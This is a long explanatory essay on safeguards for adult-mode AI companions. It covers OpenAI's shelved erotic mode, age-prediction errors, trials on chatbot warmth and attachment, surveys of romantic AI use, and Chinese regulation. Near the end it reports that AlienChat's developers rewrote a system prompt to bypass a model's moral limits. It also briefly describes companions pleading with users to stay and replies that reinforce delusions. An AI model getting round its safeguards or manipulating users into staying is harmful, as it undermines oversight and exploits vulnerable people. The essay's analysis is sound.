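# Should AI companions for verified adults carry different safeguards against dependence, delusion and crisis?

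## What an adult mode allows and which safeguards are in question

An AI companion is an AI character with which a person has an ongoing social, romantic or sexual relationship. Some companies, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer companions as their main product. Others build them into a general chatbot, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in 2025 when it gave its chatbot Grok a sexualised anime character called Ani. An adult mode lets users whom a service has judged to be adults have romantic or sexually explicit conversations that the service otherwise blocks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced such a mode in October 2025 and shelved it five months later without releasing it.

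Much of the public argument over that plan was about whether a chatbot should write erotica at all, and whether children would gain access to it. Designers also have to decide how to protect the adults who use it. Chatbots already have some protections against emotional dependence, reinforced delusions and suicidal crisis, which an adult mode could keep, strengthen or redesign.

### Three layers of rules

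Content restrictions, such as a ban on explicit sex, limit what a system may depict or say. Relationship rules cover how the system treats the user, including whether it speaks with affection, claims to have feelings or tries to talk the user out of leaving. Crisis rules determine what the system does when the user is in trouble. People often confuse the three because companion apps tend to offer sex and affection together, but a designer can change one set of rules without changing the others.

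In this hypothetical conversation, adult mode changes only the first of the system's three replies. A verified adult is role-playing a love affair with a character named Mara and asks for an explicit sex scene. The system writes it if adult mode is on and otherwise ends the scene before the sex begins. An hour later, the user says it's time to sleep because they're having breakfast with their sister in the morning. Mara warmly says good night and hopes the breakfast goes well, without sulking or pleading for ten more minutes. Then the user writes that some nights it seems they and Mara could only really be together if the user were dead. The system stops speaking as Mara, says plainly that it is an AI, asks whether the user is thinking about suicide and gives the number of a crisis line.

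In real products, content restrictions and relationship rules are hard to separate. A romance needs some affection, so a company that loosens the content restrictions for a companion will soon have to decide how far to loosen the relationship rules too. The crisis rules are easier to keep fixed on paper, but the system still has to recognize when a line about death in a romantic role-play is not part of the fiction.

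### Dependence, delusion, crisis and escalation

Attachment is an emotional bond with a companion, such as looking forward to telling it about the day, and it may be harmless. Dependence is attachment that damages the person's other relationships or well-being, or keeps them from meeting obligations, as when the same user starts ignoring friends' messages and missing work. This distinction follows OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which uses the term "emotional reliance" and separates healthy engagement from exclusive attachment with these effects.

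Delusion reinforcement means replying in a way that confirms or expands a false belief the user sincerely holds. OpenAI gives the example of a frightened user who believes that aircraft above the house are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI wants the chatbot to take the fear seriously and say that no aircraft can do this. A reinforcing reply would ask what the pilots are after. Writing a vampire novel with a chatbot does not count, because the user does not believe the vampire is real.

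Crisis response is what a system does when a user shows signs of suicide, violence or loss of contact with reality, including referral to human help. Escalation is when a conversation or relationship moves over time from ordinary intimacy towards dependence, delusion or danger. Checking messages one at a time can miss escalation, because no single message has to look alarming.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, and even 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people. OpenAI warns that such rare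 events are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially. The estimates also cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, and most of them presumably don't use it for romance, so the rates among users of an adult mode could be quite different.

### OpenAI's plan, from announcement to hold

The adult mode grew out of a February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the revision as a defence of intellectual freedom and did not mention erotica. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* described plans to allow some adult content in appropriate contexts, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, described looser rules on sexual and violent material as part of a move away from what OpenAI called "AI paternalism".

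The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still allowed erotica only "under specific circumstances", with educational, medical and historical contexts among its examples. It treated sexual content involving minors as a separate category, forbidden in every circumstance.

By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone much further by promising verified adults erotica in December. In August 2025 he had told an interviewer he was proud that the company had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He announced the new plan on X on 14 October. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of care for mental health, which made it less enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He said the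 company could now relax most of the restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and he called the principle behind the change "treat adult users like adults".

In the same post, Altman promised that ChatGPT would act like a friend, or respond in a very human-like way, for anyone who wanted that. He was therefore loosening the content restrictions and the relationship rules together, and he justified both by saying that the mental health problem was under control. When critics objected, he compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films and said that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis. The film comparison works for content restrictions but is much weaker for the other two layers, because a film does not talk back to the viewer or act like a friend.

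Two weeks after Altman's claim of mitigation, OpenAI published figures that bear on it. Clinicians compared replies from its updated GPT-5 model and the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model. In OpenAI's automated tests, which also used hard cases, the new model scored 92% compliance on conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 91% on suicide and self-harm, and 97% on emotional reliance. This looks like real progress, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI was testing ordinary ChatGPT, with its limits on erotica in place. It had also trained the updated model to tell people who prefer it to humans that it is there to add to what other people give them, not to replace those people. It is not obvious how a character playing someone's lover could say this. The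 figures therefore support Altman's claim for ordinary conversation but leave it more or less untested for romance.

In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published hours before Altman's post, OpenAI introduced a panel of outside advisers to help define healthy interactions with AI, while the company remained "responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI briefed the council on the adult mode in January 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the members unanimously objected to the plan, which OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead with. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the protections. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", pointing to users who had died by suicide after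 forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

The phrase was widely repeated. The deaths the adviser had in mind followed bonds with ordinary ChatGPT. They are a reason to worry about the rules on relationships and crises, but they can't show whether sexually explicit content would make things worse. The council was also judging a product that had no users yet, so the eight specialists' agreement is a serious warning but still a forecast. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's own staff had similar fears about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and the displacement of real relationships.

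Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* described a text-only launch, with content that an OpenAI spokesperson called smut rather than pornography.

OpenAI did not release the adult mode in December 2025, and the date slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again, saying that it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan, known internally as "Citron mode", on hold indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP story, reported that OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on how explicit chats and emotional bonds with a chatbot affect people before deciding on any product. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* added that the company thought there was not yet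 enough "empirical evidence".

The newspaper's sources gave other reasons. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and one senior employee left over it, telling the paper that AI shouldn't replace friends or family. Engineers had trouble training a model to allow some sexual content but not all of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) recounted that investors saw a risk to the company's reputation in exchange for a "relatively small upside", at a time when OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web thinks the investors may have been decisive, but that is a guess, and nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered. The hold therefore isn't evidence that an adult mode is harmful, though in five months OpenAI went from calling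 the relaxation safe to saying that the effects still needed study.

OpenAI has not formally cancelled the plan. The most recent account of its status, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), found no release date as of September, when ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual material. The design question doesn't depend on what OpenAI does next, since Grok already offers companions made for sexual role-play.

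### Age assurance and the 12% figure

An adult mode needs age assurance, which is any method of establishing that a user is an adult, from estimating age based on behaviour to checking identity documents. OpenAI began rolling out behaviour-based age estimation in January 2026. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (ARY News, 2026), a Reuters report, linked the timing to the company's preparations for adult content.

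ChatGPT first uses a model to estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time. If the model flags the account or has too little information, ChatGPT applies its protections for minors, which cover sexual and romantic role-play among other things. An adult placed under these protections by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the document itself, and then stops running age prediction on the account.

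So an adult whom the model never flags has not verified anything. The system has merely found no reason to doubt them.

The model can mistake adults for minors or minors for adults, and it was the second error that alarmed people. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system was at one point classifying about 12% of minors as adults. The Journal also reported that ChatGPT had roughly 100 million under-18 users a week, so at that rate about 12 million minors would have been classified as adults. According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

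The 12 million figure gives a sense of scale but is a poor prediction. Both inputs are round numbers from press reports. The error rate describes the system at one point in time, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, although the Financial Times was still reporting an error rate above 10% in March. The 100 million must be an estimate, since counting minors requires some way of identifying them. The error rate also probably varies by age, since a 17-year-old is surely easier to mistake for an adult than a 13-year-old.

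The multiplication also counts every minor the system would have misjudged, including those who would not have looked for erotica. It also treats age prediction as the only check. Altman had promised erotica to "verified" adults, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* noted that the ChatGPT app's code pointed to a planned age check for the mode. If every user had to pass a document check, far fewer than 12 million minors would get in. Some would still get in with a parent's account or a borrowed card, and the 12% does not include them.

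A stricter age estimate would also misclassify more adults as minors. If about 800 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are adults, wrongly flagging another 1% of them would leave 8 million more people to either send a selfie or a passport to Persona or accept a teenager's version of the product. Some adults will refuse, and those who want a private erotic conversation may be especially reluctant to show identification.

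A better age check would address only part of what the council said in January. Its warning about dependence was not limited to minors who get past the check, and a date of birth does not show how vulnerable an adult is.

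## Finding out whether romance and sex raise the risk of dependence

OpenAI's advisers predicted that AI erotica would foster unhealthy emotional dependence. Their prediction combines the claim that people come to depend on a chatbot that behaves like a lover with the claim that explicit sex makes this more likely. Researchers have tested something close to the first claim in large experiments. The evidence on the second comes only from surveys, interviews and forum posts, where the effects of sex are hard to separate from those of romance, loneliness and heavy use.

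### An experiment that turned warmth up and down

The strongest evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, studied relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that tries to build a bond between an AI and its user. It includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and shows of personal interest. If a user complains about a bad Monday, a model with little relationship-seeking might list ways to manage the workload, while one with a lot might reply that it dreads Mondays too and has been wondering how the meeting went.

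The obvious way to produce these two models is to write different instructions for each. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal processing directly. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. The researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. From these they trained one more list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations at a middle layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold replies more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength:

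*steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

The trial used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five settings of λ. The model behaves normally at 0, while 0.5 and 1 are warm settings and −0.5 and −1 are cold ones.

This let the researchers assign something like the doses in a drug trial, which participants couldn't easily change by asking. When simulated users demanded a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate check with 297 people, ratings of warmth rose steadily with λ and the model stayed coherent.

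The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. They gave half of all participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Of those who started the four-week programme, 91% reached the last session.

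### Liking it less and wanting it more

At first, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm models and risen for the cold ones. Participants still found the warm models more engaging at the end, but never found them more helpful.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6.04 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It rose over time in every group, somewhat faster with warmer models, but most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Participants with warm models also became 5.83 points more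 likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

Warm models also made people feel better understood, by about 10 points, but this feeling weakened over the weeks. In a good human relationship, one would expect the sense of being understood to grow as the early excitement wears off.

Attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at the warmest setting, perhaps because heavy displays of emotion from a machine put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.28. Ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the peak, so an adult mode that made one only slightly warmer could take it there. A character who constantly declares its love might go past the peak, at least for the average British adult. But people who sign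 up for an AI lover are not average, and nobody has measured where their attachment peaks.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. On the last day, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI, which took up their own time, or leave at once. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds were roughly twice as high as after a single session. Overall, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm model than to a cold one, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. The evidence that warmth causes attachment therefore comes mainly from participants' reports of their own feelings.

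The researchers measured participants' depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warm models made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). They slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

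The topic had a small effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debaters had improved and the others had not changed. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

People in the trial grew more attached to something that brought them no lasting benefit, which is a reason to worry about dependence. But attachment becomes dependence only when it does harm, and the trial did not find that warm models made people neglect their friends or jobs, at least on average and within a month.

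Another result is relevant to delusions. After a month with a warm model, people were more inclined to say that AI seems conscious (by 11 points) and that it actually is conscious or has feelings (by about 5 points), though most still didn't believe it. A single session did not shift the belief that AI is conscious or has feelings, so that change seems to take repeated contact. Participants applied the belief to AI in general, not only to the model they had talked to.

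### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who do badly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking (daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was) and wanting (weekly separation distress) rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more and wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more and liked it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of "dependency formation", since addicts often keep craving things they no longer enjoy.

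To express how much warmth adds to this risk, they used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

*number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)*

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, meaning one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one. That is roughly 43,000 extra people per million users. Combined with the published odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones. The researchers then compared people who had a warm model and emotional conversations with people who had a cold model and policy debates. The number needed to harm was 11, or roughly 91,000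 extra people per million, which implies that about 27% of the first group and 18% of the second showed the pattern.

Multiplying these figures by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would be a mistake, mostly because the trial compared the warm models with a deliberately cold chatbot, of a kind that few companies would want to sell. An adult mode would replace an ordinary chatbot, which is already fairly warm, so the increase in warmth would be much smaller than in the trial. The figure of 91,000 also includes the effect of switching from debating policy to discussing one's feelings, and many people already discuss their feelings with ordinary chatbots.

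The estimates are also imprecise. The first comparison was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025). The two-sided 95% interval implied by that p-value runs from about zero to 87,000 extra people per million. The combined comparison gives stronger evidence (p = 0.002), with an interval of very roughly 30,000 to 150,000.

This pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, because it depends on the direction of two trends and not their size. A person whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 while their liking fell from 80 to 78 would qualify. Nearly a fifth of the people who spent a month debating policy with a cold chatbot also qualified, and it would be odd to call them addicts. Distress rose for everyone as the study ended, so part of the "wanting" may have been regret that it was over.

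However, the trial may understate the risk for some people. Researchers paid participants to talk for five to ten minutes a day, while *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Character.ai average more than an hour a day. The trial was also unlikely to include many people in the sort of trouble the advisers had in mind. The number needed to harm is evidence that warmth pushes people in a worrying direction, but a company can't use it to work out how many of its customers will become dependent.

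### The OpenAI and MIT trial

A second large trial complicates the evidence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported on 981 people who used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists the main questions they registered in advance, including whether personal conversations would change emotional dependence.

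With time spent held constant, people given personal topics ended up slightly less dependent (0.06 points on a five-point scale) but also slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics. The engaging voice led to 0.11 points less dependence than text. Both advantages faded among people who talked for longer.

This seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations made people rely on the AI more than policy debates did, by 8.61 points out of 100. I think most of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things.

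Debating policy gives people little reason to rely on a chatbot, whereas participants who chose their own topics could talk about anything, including their problems. The personal topics in the ChatGPT trial were also structured exercises, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for, and may have worked more like a guided journal than a confidant. Together, the trials suggest that talking about private matters is not reliably harmful in itself, and that the effect depends a good deal on how the chatbot responds.

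Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people. Critics of companions tend to cite this result, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Few participants were heavy users, with average use of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of about 28.

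The researchers in the trial randomly gave each voice user a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. People whose voice was of the opposite gender to their own finished more dependent, by 0.16 points, and lonelier. Attraction might explain this, but the evidence is weak because this was one of many exploratory comparisons and the analysis did not account for which gender participants were attracted to.

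### Romantic and sexual users in surveys

Neither trial was about romance, so evidence on people with AI lovers has to come from surveys. The best known is a 2025 survey of nearly 3,000 American adults by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, a summary by two of the researchers, reports that 19% of participants had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner, and 7% used such companions for sexual purposes. Among men aged 18 to 30 the figures were 31% and 14%, and among women of that age 23% and 7%. The survey deliberately included extra young adults, so the overall percentages may be too high for the country as a whole.

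Users in this survey had worse mental health than non-users. More than half of the men who used AI for romantic or sexual purposes were at risk of depression on a standard questionnaire, almost double the rate among other men, and more than half reported high levels of loneliness. Over 60% of women who used these platforms were at risk of depression. But the summary combines the mental health figures for romantic and sexual users, so it can't show whether the 7% fared any worse than people who only wanted company.

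Dolan (2025), in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*, describes a journal article on romantic and sexual AI use in the United States that also found more depression and lower life satisfaction among more frequent users. The article appears to come from the same research group, so it probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

For *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. They found that 15% often chatted with a romantic AI companion, 13% often role-played romantically or sexually with one, 11% often used one to generate explicit material, and 8% often masturbated while talking to one. Their analysis of relationships singled out the 9% who often both chatted and role-played. After adjusting for age, sex, education and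 a few other traits, they estimated that 28% of these heavy users had a highly stable relationship, against 42% of everyone else. Heavy users were also less likely to communicate well with their partners (74% against 82%).

But they were more likely to be highly satisfied with the relationship (57% against 49%), a difference that came entirely from satisfaction with physical intimacy. They also reported having sex with their partners more often, which doesn't fit well with the theory that AI sex replaces human sex. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that the satisfaction is "fragile" and comes from avoiding difficult conversations. That is possible, but the survey didn't test it. They acknowledge that a bad relationship could lead people to use a companion in the first place.

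There are other reasons to be cautious about the report. Its publishers exist to promote marriage and family life, and it calls AI intimacy "counterfeit" before presenting any results. It also contradicts itself in places. In the executive summary, 68% of regular users find it easier to discuss their feelings with a companion than with real people, but in the main text the figure is 88%.

### Benefits and harms in users' own accounts

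Many users say companions help them. In a May 2026 poll, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 59% said AI gives them the support they need, and 39% had found its advice on their romantic or sexual relationships helpful. In Willoughby and colleagues' survey, 68% of companion users believed the companion improved their human relationships, although 54% also used it to replace particular ones.

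Interviews show that the same AI romance can both help and harm someone. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had had an AI romance between the ages of 18 and 25, 12 of whom also annotated key moments from their chat histories. Most thought the relationship had been good for them overall. They described feeling more confident and less anxious, and some said they had learned to communicate better or to expect better treatment from a human partner. Several had also become less interested in finding a human partner. Seven had broken up with their companion, and five of them went back. One woman said that being without her companion "feels like taking drugs", apparently meaning withdrawal.

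Among the people who used their companions for sex, some struggled and others didn't. One young man used his companion largely for sexual conversation while he was revising for exams, and stopped needing it when they were over. Another valued having sex with his AI boyfriend, hid the relationship from disapproving friends and said he couldn't stop. The woman who compared it to drugs had imagined a pregnancy with her companion and shopped for baby clothes with him in role play. Sixteen people are far too few to establish a pattern, but these cases show why a rule that covers only explicit content would miss a good deal of dependence.

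Larger collections of online posts suggest the same. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, read 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. They sorted most of them into escapist role play (125 cases), emotional attachment to a companion (86) and compulsive question-asking (13). Sexual content appeared in some cases but was not strongly associated with any one type. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, their counts don't measure how common addiction is.

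In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set, 248,830 Reddit posts, from which they extracted 8,207 interactions with companions. They grouped these by the role the AI played and looked for signs of addiction in the users' descriptions. When the AI was a romantic partner, users often showed signs of strong attachment (15%) and of using the AI to manage their mood (38%). Disruption to daily life and offline relationships came up more with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). If that holds up, romance is a good predictor of attachment but a poorer one of dependence. It may not, because the researchers inferred the signs from text, and people might be more willing to complain about a coach than about a lover.

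### Do lonely people choose companions?

Self-selection could also explain the survey results. Lonely or depressed people may be more likely to seek out an AI partner, in which case users would look worse off than non-users even if companions had no effect. None of the surveys can rule this out, because they measured people only once and can't show whether the distress or the companion use came first. A press release for the Wheatley survey, reposted as Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines*, acknowledges that the direction of causation is unresolved.

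Selection probably explains at least part of the link. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study repeatedly said they turned to AI because they were lonely, had cold or abusive families, or were going through a break-up. Loneliness was also common among the companion cases that Shen and colleagues collected. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes a study in which 68% of chat sessions involved romantic or intimate role play and people who mainly wanted companionship had markedly lower well-being (a correlation of −0.47). The article notes that these people probably already lacked close relationships.

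The simplest version of the theory, that AI lovers console single people, doesn't fit the evidence so well. In *Secret Soulmates*, 17% of married young adults often chatted with a romantic companion, compared with 13% of those who were dating. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* suggests that people in relationships may be at least as likely as single people to use one, but the survey can't establish this because it included no single people. People can also be lonely in a relationship. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to her AI companion while her boyfriend was threatening to leave.

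The trial by Kirk and colleagues deserves more weight than any survey here because it assigned people to models at random. Lonely people were as likely to get a cold model as a warm one, so self-selection can't explain why the warm models produced more attachment. Self-selection is still a good explanation for the depression and loneliness in the surveys, especially as the trial found no effect of warmth on either.

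Both explanations can be true. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited from a Chinese-language online community, and concluded that a companion amplifies the user's existing emotional state. If so, a companion might help one person through a bad patch and draw another further into isolation. The trial's null result on health would then be less reassuring, because an average effect of zero could hide both gains and losses. This is still a hypothesis, since it comes from interviews with people who were still in these relationships. Researchers could test it by measuring people's state of mind before they start using a companion and following them for a year or more.

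Nobody has results of that kind yet. Psychiatric Times (2026) notes that there are no long-term data on the psychological harms of AI romance.

### Nobody has tested explicit sex separately

Kirk and colleagues varied warmth but not explicitness. Fang and colleagues varied voices and topics, none of them sexual. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested a real companion app by assigning people to chat with Replika or to do something without AI, but that design can't separate the effects of romance or sex from those of the companion's other features. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no trial that randomly assigned adults to sexual or non-sexual versions of the same companion. A medical or psychology journal could have published one, though none of the studies discussed here draws on such a trial.

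Sexual pleasure is a strong reward, so a companion that provides it might bring people back more often and get them to disclose more. But some people may treat an erotic chatbot much as they treat pornography and close it when they have finished. Web traffic slightly supports the second possibility. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) found that romantic and sexual sites receive 44% of British visits to AI companion platforms, but that their users stay for less time and return less often than users of mixed-purpose companions. Traffic is a crude measure, however, and a few people could be using these sites compulsively even if most people's visits are short.

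The closest thing to a natural experiment came in February 2023, when Replika abruptly removed erotic role play and many users reacted with grief. But the change also altered how their companions treated them, so it can't isolate the effect of sex either.

A proper test would recruit consenting adults who already use romantic companions and randomise warmth and explicitness separately. Two groups would get equally warm companions, one that writes explicit scenes and one that ends the scene before the sex. Two more groups would get cooler versions of each. The study would need to record loneliness at the start and track attachment, missed work, lost sleep and time with friends. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the earlier trial (21% versus 25%) would take roughly 2,900 people. Testing whether explicit scenes add more risk with a warm companion than with a cool one would take about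 four times as many, if that effect were of similar size. OpenAI, which has 900 million weekly users, could easily run a trial that large, and it gave the need for research on explicit chats and emotional bonds as a reason for putting its adult mode on hold.

Until someone runs such a trial, designers have experimental grounds for limiting how strongly a romantic companion encourages users to bond with it. They have no comparable grounds for treating explicit scenes as an additional cause of dependence, or for assuming the scenes are harmless.

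## Checking what laws, app stores and companies already require

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for that trial. A company launching an adult mode today would face rules in China, several American states, the EU, the UK and Australia, as well as app store conditions. Some of these rules apply to minors, some to sexual content, and some to products that keep up an emotional relationship with the user.

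When a service verifies an adult and unlocks explicit scenes, the rules that apply depend on what triggers each one. Rules for minors stop applying. Rules on sexual content start to apply, and may require an age check or, in China, forbid the scenes. Rules on emotional relationships apply as before. None of the laws discussed here treats explicit conversations as a reason to require stronger protection against dependence or suicide.

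### China's rules on emotional relationships

China has the broadest of these laws on emotional relationships with AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law covers services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. That includes an AI girlfriend, even if her conversations are never sexual. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they provide continuing emotional interaction.

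Most of the duties protect adults as well as children. Article 8 bans providers from pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. It is unclear whether a provider must do all of this to break the rule. The translated clause reads as if it must, so a companion that made someone dependent without harming their friendships might be legal. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* treats inducing dependence and damaging relationships as separate violations. On that stricter reading, many romantic companions could break the rule.

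Article 10 also bars providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or get people addicted. They must be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.

Under Article 18, providers must remind all users, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch the time. If a provider notices that someone is becoming dependent or addicted, it must also display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from an AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists both as steps for users who show signs of dependence, but the two-hour reminder applies to everyone. Under Article 19, a service must also stop promptly when a user asks to leave and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, so Mara, the companion in the earlier example, could not legally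 plead for ten more minutes.

If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, the provider must intervene to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires providers to collect these contact details when people sign up, so an adult who keeps an AI partner secret might have to name a sister or friend whom the provider could later call. Such a call could save a life, but users could also learn to hide suicidal feelings from the companion.

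The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a company the size of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, the regulators' power to shut down a service matters far more than the fines.

### Sexual content is illegal in China even for adults

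Article 8 also bans content that spreads obscenity or pornography, with no exception for verified adults. Adults in China may therefore have an AI partner but not an erotic one, and a company could not make an explicit mode legal there by adding safeguards against dependence.

Developers have gone to prison for building an AI companion, under criminal law that predates the new measures. On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai court ruled on the appeal of two people behind AlienChat, a companion app with about 116,000 registered users. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (扬子晚报, 2026) describes how the developers connected the app to a foreign language model and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's replies, to get round its moral limits. Police examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 as obscene. Of the 150 users,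 141 had at least one chat classified this way.

The court kept the sentences at four years and 18 months. It changed the offence from making obscene material for profit to making and spreading it, even though each chat was between one user and a machine.

A court in Zhejiang province convicted six people over a similar service that also generated images. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. According to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the model's output. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months. One of the judges said that sentencing should distinguish private interaction from public circulation, so privacy may reduce the punishment without making the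 service legal.

### What changed from the December 2025 draft

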